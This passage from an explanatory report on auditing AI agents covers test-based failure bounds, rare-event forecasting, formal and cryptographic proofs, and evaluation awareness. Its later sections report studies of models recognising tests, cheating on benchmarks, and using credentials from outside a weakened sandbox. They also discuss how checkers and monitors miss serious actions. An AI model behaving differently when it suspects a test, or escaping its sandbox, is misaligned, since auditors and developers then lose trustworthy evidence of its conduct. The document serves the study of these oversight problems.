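The third assumption, that the system stays the same, fails whenever the developer fixes something. After one failure in 10,000 tasks, the company will want to repair the fault and count the other 9,999 tasks as successes, but those tasks tested the agent as it was before the repair. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired software for a long time seems to be the only way to rule this out. Repairing a trained model is probably riskier, because further training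 can change behaviour unrelated to the fault. If the company releases a new version every month, no version will complete three million tasks.

Repairs also bring smaller gains over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system that its developers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

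Finally, a test is clean only if nothing went wrong, so the bound depends on how reliably the checkers notice serious actions. If they catch half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If they never look at access rights, the auditor cannot learn from any number of tests whether the agent changes them. AI graders can check far more tasks than people can, but Angell and colleagues, who used them, say that they are fallible and could miss harmful behaviour by a capable, misaligned system. An agent may also behave unusually well because it recognises a test.

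The auditor can estimate how often the checkers miss serious actions by secretly planting, say, 100 of them among the test records. If the checkers find all 100, the 3/*n* bound implies that they probably miss no more than 3 per cent of actions like the planted ones. False alarms also matter, because a grader that wrongly flags one task in 1,000 will produce 3,000 false alarms in three million tasks, and a tired reviewer could easily dismiss a real alarm mixed in with them.

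### Getting more from the same tests

An auditor who knows which tasks are dangerous can concentrate the tests on them. Suppose 1 per cent of customers' tasks give the agent administrator rights, and it can't take a serious unauthorised action without them. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would include only about 100 of this kind. With stratified sampling, the auditor divides the tasks into groups, tests the dangerous group heavily, and weights the results by each group's share of real use. If all 10,000 tests come from the dangerous group and the agent takes no serious unauthorised action in any of them, the bound is 3 in 10,000 within that group and 3 in a million overall.

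This bound is 100 times tighter than before for the same testing effort, and is close to the company's claim. But the improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the other 99 per cent of tasks are harmless. The argument is strong if the permission system makes serious actions impossible in those tasks. If the auditor merely thinks such actions are unlikely, the bound covers only 1 per cent of the agent's work, and there is no bound on the rest.

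The auditor can also break a rare failure into stages that are each more common. For example, the company's claim holds if its safeguards miss fewer than one attempted serious action in 2,000, and 6,000 blocked attempts in a row would support this. But the agent makes only two attempts per 1,000 tasks, so the auditor would need three million tasks, as many as before. This approach requires fewer tasks only if the auditor creates the attempts artificially, for example by training a copy of the agent to misbehave. The auditor then has to assume that artificial attempts are as hard to stop as natural ones. A filter that catches every crude deletion might miss one that the agent hides, perhaps unintentionally, inside a routine backup script.

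*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to text, multiplying the chances of moving from each level of a danger score to the next. The method needs a score that rises as the system approaches a failure. Such a score is plausible for an agent that finds a password, uses it, and then opens the payroll, but less plausible for one that misreads a character in a command and deletes the wrong disk, with no milder failures beforehand.

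An auditor can also search directly for the inputs that make the system behave worst. A search may find these inputs far sooner than random tests would, but it doesn't tell the auditor how often customers will supply them. If a search finds nothing, the auditor may have looked in the wrong place. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs for any search to cover thoroughly.

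Conservative Bayesian inference addresses a different problem: few auditors can honestly say how likely they think each possible failure rate is. The auditor states only the beliefs they can defend and assumes the least favourable version of everything else. Suppose other evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence that the agent's failure rate is no higher than one in a million, and the auditor can't say more. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly one in a million or very slightly higher. The auditor can't tell these two apart by testing, so their confidence in the claim stays at 90 per cent however many tasks the agent completes without failing.

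Clean tests do help with a looser claim. After about 39,000 of them, the same auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 20 in a million, whereas the 3/*n* bound alone would require 150,000. The smaller number depends on the original 90 per cent being justified. The looser claim also wouldn't help customers much here, since they lose money at any rate above 2 in a million.

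A staged release provides evidence that test environments can't, because it involves real customers, tools and consequences. If the company gave the agent to 5 per cent of its customers for six months, it would do 300,000 tasks, and a clean record would give an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the failure rate. That bound would hold only if the company left the agent unchanged throughout and customers noticed and reported what went wrong. The first customers to volunteer may also be unusually competent. The main drawback is that any failures affect real people, which is tolerable when the worst outcome is an hour's lost service but not when it is a disaster.

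A system can fail badly even after a long record of reliable use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of lost service a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate failure rates that are too low to observe by ordinary testing. Most of this work uses the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may give a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully in a single standard run. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

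An auditor who has seen no failures can therefore still learn from the probability of a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this probability for each request in a small test set. They converted the probabilities to a scale on which the ten highest usually fall close to a straight line, then extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. They used sets of 900 requests to forecast misuse in sets of 90,000, and 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

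The forecast assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that if one request in 100 million is of an unusually dangerous kind, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion real requests will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary requests. They tried the method on toxic messages from real users, to estimate how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word, and it underestimated the risk for all eleven models.

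Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, a password game and a simple grid world, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. An auditor would want to check the trained model on kinds of input that the training didn't include, since the forecast might have improved only for the kinds it did include.

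Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails without relying on straight-line extrapolation. The researcher makes an altered copy of the model that fails more often, collects its failures, and reduces the weight of each according to how much more likely the copy was than the original to produce it. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

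In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, down to one in a billion. Their simplest setting tested whether particular words or fragments appeared in the output. For the rarest events in that setting, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But they used small models with fixed prompts, and their errors were still large. On the smaller model, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95 per cent of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

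An altered copy can also fail in different ways from the original. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a forum post about a related method, gives an example. Suppose the altered copy has learned to insult people by calling them "numbskull", while the original is more likely to say "buffoon". The researcher will collect many answers containing "numbskull", miss those containing "buffoon", and report far too low a rate of insults. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original. They use the model's internal activity to judge which half-written answers seem to be heading for a failure, and repeatedly shift effort towards those. This is efficient only if the internal activity does indicate that a failure is coming.

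None of these methods could yet settle the invented audit. A forecast within a factor of ten is impressive when the alternative is no estimate, but it could put the rate at 2 in a million, at which customers break even, when the true rate is 20 in a million, at which they lose heavily. Most of the experiments also concern single replies, whereas the agent carries out long tasks in systems that change as it works. For now, an auditor could use such forecasts to decide where to test harder and to challenge claims that look too optimistic.

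The table shows how many clean tests would support a claimed failure rate at 95 per cent confidence if all four assumptions held. The last column gives the time the invented agent would need to complete them at its normal pace.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Time for the clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 13 minutes |
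| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 22 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 3 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 250 years |

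## Using proofs and other formal evidence

The invented agent, at its normal pace, would need 250 years to complete enough failure-free tests to support a failure rate of one in a billion. A formal proof can rule out a failure in every case it covers, even infinitely many, without anyone running the program. Boyer and Moore's *Program Verification* explains that programs can be regarded as mathematical objects, so we can prove things about them much as we do about triangles.

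Proofs can establish much about the software around an AI model, but so far very little about the model itself. Cryptographic proofs can instead show that the model a company runs is the one the auditor examined.

### What a proof about a program establishes

A proof about a program needs a mathematical description of how the program runs, a specification of the properties it should have, and assumptions about its surroundings, such as that the disk stores whatever the program writes to it. The proof shows that the program has the specified properties whenever the description is accurate and the assumptions hold.

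Suppose the agent has to ask a small program, the permission checker, before it does anything. The checker compares the requested action with a list of allowed actions:

1. If the list is empty, refuse.
2. If the requested action matches the first item on the list, approve it.
3. Otherwise, cross off the first item and go back to step 1.

The specification is that the checker never approves an action that isn't on the list. We can prove this by induction. If the list is empty, the checker refuses everything, so it can't approve a forbidden action. Suppose the checker meets the specification for every list of ten items. Given a list of eleven, it can approve an action in only two ways. Either the action matches the first item, or the checker approves it from the remaining ten, which by our assumption means it is one of those ten. In both cases the action is on the list. The same reasoning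 applies from any length to the next, so the checker meets the specification for a list of any length.

The proof is much stronger evidence than three million clean tests, but it doesn't show that the list is right. If an engineer adds "change access rights" to the list by mistake, the checker will let the agent give itself access to the payroll, and the proof will still be correct. The proof would also hold for a checker that refused every request. To rule that out, the specification would also have to require the checker to approve everything on the list.

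The assumptions can also fail. The checker compares names, so a name must refer to the same thing during the check and when the computer carries out the action. If the list allows the agent to empty a folder called "temporary", but somebody has turned that name into a shortcut to the customer's contracts, the checker will approve the action and the agent will delete the contracts.

### Proofs in the invented audit

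The company claims that its agent will take a serious unauthorised action in fewer than one in a million tasks. The auditor could ask for proofs about several parts of the system:

| Part of the system | What a proof could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission checker | It never approves an action that isn't on the list | Whether the list is right |
| Approval step | No deletion runs without an approval from somebody on the staff list | Whether that person read the request |
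| Access controls | A user without administrator rights can't change anybody's access | Whether the agent can log in as somebody else |
| Log | The agent can't alter or erase an entry | Whether the entries have enough detail to reveal a serious action |
| Neural network | Almost nothing relevant to the claim | What the agent will try to do |

The action filter could belong in either group. If it follows fixed rules, the company can probably prove that it blocks every command the rules describe. If it is a second neural network that judges whether a command looks dangerous, the auditor will have to test it.

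Even a proof about a small part of the system can make the tests more informative. Stratified sampling, for example, supports the company's claim only if the agent can't take a serious unauthorised action in the 99 per cent of tasks where it lacks administrator rights. If the company proves this, 30,000 clean tests in the 1 per cent where it has them would support a rate of one in a million. They would cost $300,000, compared with $30 million for three million ordinary tests.

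The saving depends on the proof's assumption that in the other 99 per cent of tasks, the agent has only the rights the customer gave it. The agent would break this assumption if it found an administrator's password in a file and logged in with it, which is the kind of failure the auditor is worried about. The company could make the assumption much safer by requiring a physical key as well as a password for administrator logins. Otherwise, the auditor should also test how often the agent uses passwords it finds.

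### Where the bugs were in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems whose developers had proved important parts of them correct. Each system spread its work over several computers, which had to stay consistent even when messages went missing or, in two of the systems, when a computer crashed. The researchers spent more than eight months on the search and found 16 bugs:

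- 11 were in or around the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system.
- Two were in specifications.
- Three were in the tools that the developers used to check the proofs.

They found no bugs in the protocols, the complicated rules for keeping the computers consistent, which were the main subject of the proofs.

Many of the bugs came from ordinary wrong assumptions. One system's code assumed that each customer request would arrive in one piece, and it crashed when a request didn't. The same system erased its old saved copy of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. A customer could also hide a second command inside the first, because the code didn't handle line breaks properly. An AI agent could have the same problem if the checker approved "list the files" and the computer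 also ran a deletion from the next line.

The specification for another system, IronFleet, didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. The program did have this protection, but the researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet also came with a tool that stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so if the prover crashed, the tool reported that any program had passed, even one containing an obviously false statement. The crash was caused by a library in the same package that was incompatible with the prover.

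The three proved systems were research prototypes and a small sample. The absence of protocol bugs is still impressive, because Fonseca and colleagues found 12 of them in a year of bug reports from four unproved systems. They warn against comparing the two groups directly, since the unproved systems were larger and had many more users. But they plausibly explain the absence by arguing that a bug can survive in the proved part only if a mistake in the specification or the tools happens to hide it.

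Auditors who receive a proof should therefore spend most of their time on the specification, the proof tool and the code that connects the verified program to the rest of the system. They can check the connecting code with ordinary tests. They can deliberately break the program and see whether the proof fails, a check that would have exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification. They can also test whether the tool accepts a proof of a false statement. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built from such checks could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

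### Whether a proof needs readers

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that proofs about programs shouldn't give anyone much confidence. Even in mathematics, they wrote, a proof is "only one step in the direction of confidence". Other mathematicians find mistakes in it by reading it, reworking it and using the result in their own proofs. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for 11 years before Heawood found the flaw. Belief in a theorem therefore grows through use and discussion, much as system dynamicists think confidence in a simulation does.

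De Millo and colleagues thought proofs about programs could never go through this process because they are too long and tedious for anyone to read. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would know the program met its specification, but not how reliable or safe it was, or what would happen outside its limits. They feared that people who trusted such a message would remove other protections. The makers of the Therac-25 made a similar mistake when they left out hardware safeguards, though they were relying on tests and past use rather than a proof.

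People start with an informal idea of what they want, and somebody has to turn it into a formal specification. No formal proof can show that the specification matches the original idea.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, objected on different grounds. He accepted that we can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract structure, but argued that a running program is part of the physical world. Logic can't guarantee that a memory chip will work tomorrow, so he considered a completely reliable proof of a program's performance "not even a theoretical possibility".

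Ten computer scientists replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), accusing Fetzer of attacking a straw man. They said researchers in the field had carefully described the limits of their proofs and didn't promise an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that some leading figures had come close to promising one. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but can't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but isn't conclusive. An auditor doesn't need to take sides, because both could accept the finding that "the checker meets this specification, provided that the processor and the operating system work as described".

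Machine-checked proofs are a better answer to De Millo and colleagues. A program called a proof assistant checks every step, so nobody has to read all 20,000 lines. People can concentrate on the specification, which is often much shorter than the program, and on the proof assistant, which other researchers use and test on unrelated problems. By 2017 researchers had produced machine-checked proofs for the core of an operating system and for a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor. This refuted De Millo and colleagues' prediction that the message would never read "VERIFIED" for a real program of any size.

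In a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport said that the paper made excellent observations but presented a false choice between sensible engineering without proofs and a naive faith in them. *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019) reported that the paper would appear in a collection of classic computer science papers, although a colleague of the collection's editor had complained of "polemical overreach".

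The paper's point about informal specifications has held up well. When Fonseca and colleagues reported the gap in IronFleet's specification, the developers didn't consider it a bug, because they understood a technical term differently, and no proof assistant could have settled that disagreement. For the invented agent, the auditor should ask several customers' administrators what each item on the list of allowed actions would let the agent do.

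### How far proofs about neural networks reach

Most proofs about neural networks concern small changes to an input. Suppose a network correctly identifies a picture of a handwritten 7. A researcher might try to prove that it will still classify the picture as a 7 when any combination of pixels becomes slightly lighter or darker. There are far too many combinations to test individually, so verification tools calculate with ranges of pixel values.

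For example, suppose part of a network computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible result is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the highest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the result is positive for every such input. A tool can pass these ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for "7" is higher than the highest possible score for any other digit, the tool has proved the property.

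But the ranges usually become too wide as they pass through the network. Suppose two parts of the network both pass on the value *a*, and a later part subtracts one from the other. The answer is always zero, but a tool that tracks only ranges will compute a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this accumulate over many layers, until the tool can't rule anything out. Splitting the range of *a* in half and treating each half separately reduces the error, but doing this for 100 inputs would produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Much of the research is about tracking the links between values and choosing which ranges to split.

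Researchers hold an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the latest rules for which results are available. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours for each set. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. One tool, NNV, includes a method that handles larger networks better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

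Proofs are even harder to produce for language models. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), two of the main techniques, abstract interpretation (which includes the calculation with ranges) and automatic logic solvers, so far work only for small networks. Most defences for language models have no provable guarantees, and neither does the usual training from human feedback. A small change in meaning also has no good mathematical description. Making every pixel 1 per cent darker barely changes a picture of a 7, but adding one word, "don't", to "delete the archive" reverses the instruction. The paper forecasts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

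Gross et al. (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs of a network's accuracy by first understanding how the network works. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 17 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves how accurate it is, but this soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

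A researcher who understands the network can reason about many inputs at once. They might show that the network gives more weight to larger numbers, then calculate the worst that the rest of the network could do, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the researcher's explanation of the network leaves out something important, this minimum will be far below the network's real accuracy, so the proof also tests the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to test explanations and cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025.

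The method has not been applied to anything close to a modern language model. The networks had one layer and lacked standard components, and the task was a toy problem. Gross and colleagues identified the main obstacle as small, patternless errors. A proof has to assume that all these errors push in the worst direction at once, and over many steps their total can overwhelm the result. The researchers suggest that future work might estimate the typical case instead, which would be useful but would not be a proof.

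Others hope to replace the network with something easier to analyse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for exact matches between kinds of transformer and simpler, well-understood models of computation. Such a match could show what a given design can and can't compute. To assess the invented agent, an auditor would also need to know what that agent's network had learned in training.

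### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple et al. (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems so that each comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Their scheme has three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are unacceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

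For the invented agent, the world model would describe the customer's files, accounts and permissions, and what each command does to them. The specification might forbid any change to access rights that the customer hadn't authorised. The verifier could check each plan the agent proposed instead of analysing the neural network, and the system would carry out only the plans that passed. This would avoid most of the difficulties with proofs about large networks.

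The world model is the hardest part to trust. Computers are unusually easy to describe because people designed them to follow rules, but even a description of a computer system has gaps. For example, whether a deletion stops a service for more than an hour may depend on how quickly an engineer answers the phone. For a claim that a chatbot can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, the world model would have to cover what the amateur does with the answers and how the organisms behave. As Oreskes and colleagues argued about groundwater, nobody can prove that a model of an open system is complete.

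Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should cover every future effect that matters for safety, but it doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. A verifier may also use several world models. Where possible, a model should be cautious and allow for more than could really happen. In the invented case, a cautious model could assume that anybody in the company might open any shared folder. A plan that passes under this assumption should also be safe in reality, where fewer people open the folders.

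However, a world model can be too cautious to be useful. If it includes the possibility that any command might crash the server, the verifier will reject every plan, and the agent will be safe but unable to do anything. A cautious model also protects only against dangers that somebody thought to include. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the model omits something that makes the real failure rate much higher, no proof from the verifier can give customers the 95 per cent confidence they need.

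The proposal is therefore most promising for narrow systems in well-understood environments, such as software that controls access to a database. The more ambitious version seems to be at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn their world models from experience, in a form that people can analyse mathematically. It cites methods that can measure how far a learned model differs from the real environment, but presents the whole scheme as a vision for the next generation of agents.

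### Proving which model is running

An audit is little use to customers if the company later replaces the model. A cheaper model may look much the same from outside, and customers see only its answers. Cryptographic proofs can expose the switch without revealing the model's weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main ingredients, which an audit could use as follows:

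1. The company computes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match with different ones. The auditor confirms that it belongs to the model they tested and publishes it.
2. When the model answers a customer, the company produces a proof that the answer came from weights with that fingerprint.
3. The customer checks the proof, usually within a few seconds.

The customer can check the proof without repeating the company's calculation. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so the company's claim amounts to a set of very long sums. In each round of a method called sumcheck, the customer's computer sends a random number and the company's computer answers with a short formula. Each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. If the company lied about the total, its later answers would have to fit random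 numbers it couldn't foresee, and it would almost certainly fail the check.

The proof shows that the company did a particular calculation, which could still produce a harmful answer. If the agent wipes a customer's database, a valid proof would establish only that the audited model gave the command. The proof also has to cover the action filter, or the company could switch the filter off without affecting the proof. The systems measured by Xia and colleagues first convert the model to simpler, less precise numbers, which could slightly change its behaviour. The auditor should test the converted version if customers will use it.

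Hardware attestation is an alternative. A processor with a protected area takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer compares the fingerprint with the one in the audit report. Attestation can cover the filter and the permission checker as well as the model. Xia and colleagues describe such hardware as fast, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area.

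Either method would catch the configuration drift that Brundage and colleagues worry about, as long as the fingerprint covers the part that drifted. These methods cannot show that the system was safe when it was audited.

### What cryptographic proofs cost

Checking a cryptographic proof takes little compute, but producing one is slow because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using arithmetic that AI chips weren't built for. Xia and colleagues report that a prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters.

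*DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token (a word or part of one), whereas some newer systems prove a whole answer at once. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the network separately, which lets many machines share the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the time to milliseconds by revealing only the values along a path through the network, so it is more of a spot check than a full proof.

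*zkLLMPoT* (2026) concerns proving that a model performs as well as its developer says on inputs the auditor chooses. Such a proof could help an auditor check a result without access to the weights, but it covers only some of the model's operations. The proof took only about eight times as long for a model 104 times as large.

The figures below come from different machines and settings, so they give only a rough comparison.

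| What the proof covers | Parameters in the model | Reported speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | About 13 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| One full calculation by an older method | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes, and 2.4 seconds to check | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| A whole generated text | 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute | Xia and colleagues |
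| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself | Xia and colleagues |
| Performance on 512 tokens, some operations only | 13 billion | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| A generated text, according to a vendor's blog | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | Xia and colleagues |

The vendor's figure would be a huge improvement if it is right, but it hasn't been through peer review.

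Suppose the invented agent uses a 13-billion-parameter model and 5,000 tokens per task. At the speed in the first row, proving each token takes about 0.4 seconds, so proofs for a million tasks a month would keep roughly 750 processors busy. At $2 per processor-hour, this would cost about $1.1 million a month, more than half of what the agent saves its customers. Proofs for a larger model would cost more.

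Random checks are far cheaper. The company could commit to its answers as it produces them, and the auditor could then choose 300 tasks a month and demand proofs for them, which would cost about $330. If the company had used a different model for 1 per cent of tasks, the auditor would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

A smaller fraction could still matter. Suppose the company used an unaudited model for one task in 1,000, and that model took a serious unauthorised action once in every 1,000 tasks it handled. This would add about one serious action a month, which alone would make the company's claim false. With 300 checks, the chance of detecting the switch would be only 26 per cent. With 3,000 checks, it would be 95 per cent, and the proofs would cost about $3,300 a month.

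## Testing for behaviour the system hides from its auditors

A cryptographic proof can show that the invented company runs the same agent that the auditor tested, but not that the agent behaves the same way for customers as it did for the auditor. The 3/*n* bound assumes that it does. Suppose the agent recognises 8,000 of the 10,000 test tasks as tests and is more careful with them. Only the other 2,000 are then a fair guide to its normal behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the auditor has no bound, and adding more tasks that it recognises wouldn't provide one.

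A system can also do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous abilities, or get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the marking. It can do any of this without a plan against its developer, because training rewards high scores and a model can learn to look for whatever produces them.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. A model may write "This appears to be a test" in its reasoning text, which researchers call verbalised awareness. It may also recognise the test without writing so, and then only its internal activity can reveal the awareness. Awareness does not harm the audit if the model behaves exactly as it would have without it.

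OpenAI has found that each generation of its models is better at spotting tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models notice invented data, tools that give inconsistent answers, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction. A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may therefore look artificial to the next. For example, an auditor's copy of a customer's system might have convincing files and accounts but no new email since it was copied.

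Ordinary training can make a model reason more about grading and oversight. OpenAI found this in some of its models as capabilities training progressed. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review each test transcript, and a judge model scored how far awareness of the test had shaped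 a real choice. *Evaluation Awareness* (hugobowne) is an unofficial summary of an earlier system card, the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Models | What the researchers counted | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six OpenAI models | Test runs in which the reasoning text mentioned a test | 57.0 to 83.7% | Infobae |
| The same six | Real tasks in which it did so | 4.6 to 23.5% | Infobae |
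| Claude Mythos Preview | Test transcripts with internal signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test | About 29% | hugobowne |
| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Test transcripts in which awareness shaped a real choice | 32%, 35%, 36% and 43% | cheema |

The rows aren't comparable, since the tests and definitions differ. The second row shows that models also mistake real work for a test, so a model's remark that it is being tested doesn't prove that it can tell tests from real work. The figures for Mythos Preview suggest that reading the reasoning text is not enough. Anthropic found clear signs of awareness in about 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, and in 6.5 per cent of all turns the signs were only internal. An auditor who read only the text would have missed roughly six in seven of the turns with signs of awareness.

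The problem extends beyond American companies. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What awareness does to a result

Hsu and Arnesen tested whether agents respect a warning they come across during a task. All six models did so less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, which is that models behave better when they recognise a test.

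The models' guesses about what the test measured seem to explain much of this. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3 per cent in runs where the model correctly guessed in its reasoning text that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8 per cent in runs where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. The lower rate makes sense, because an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted trick will ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen also found by experiment that telling the models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong objective shifted their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample.

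Other results suggest the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable models tended to cheat and added one sentence, which said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative. The added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so this may be another case of a model responding to the objective.

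*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that verbalised awareness had little effect on the answers of open-weight models, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety test. It also describes an experiment in which models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so searching their reasoning text for signs of awareness would not have caught the change.

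An auditor therefore can't correct results by subtracting a fixed amount from every good score. A good score is also harder to interpret when models show increasing signs of awareness that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep them away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. The improvement could be real, or partly an effect of that suspicion. cheema complains that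 Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, which a reader would need to tell these explanations apart.

In the invented audit, serious unauthorised actions are too rare to compare between tests and real use, so the auditor can compare a more common behaviour instead. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation before 30 per cent of large deletions in the tests but only 12 per cent of similar deletions in customers' logs. The tests are then not showing its normal behaviour, and the auditor should find out why before relying on them. Matching figures would give some reassurance, though the agent could still behave differently in the rare cases that matter.

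### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and works out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may itself need only ten minutes for a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

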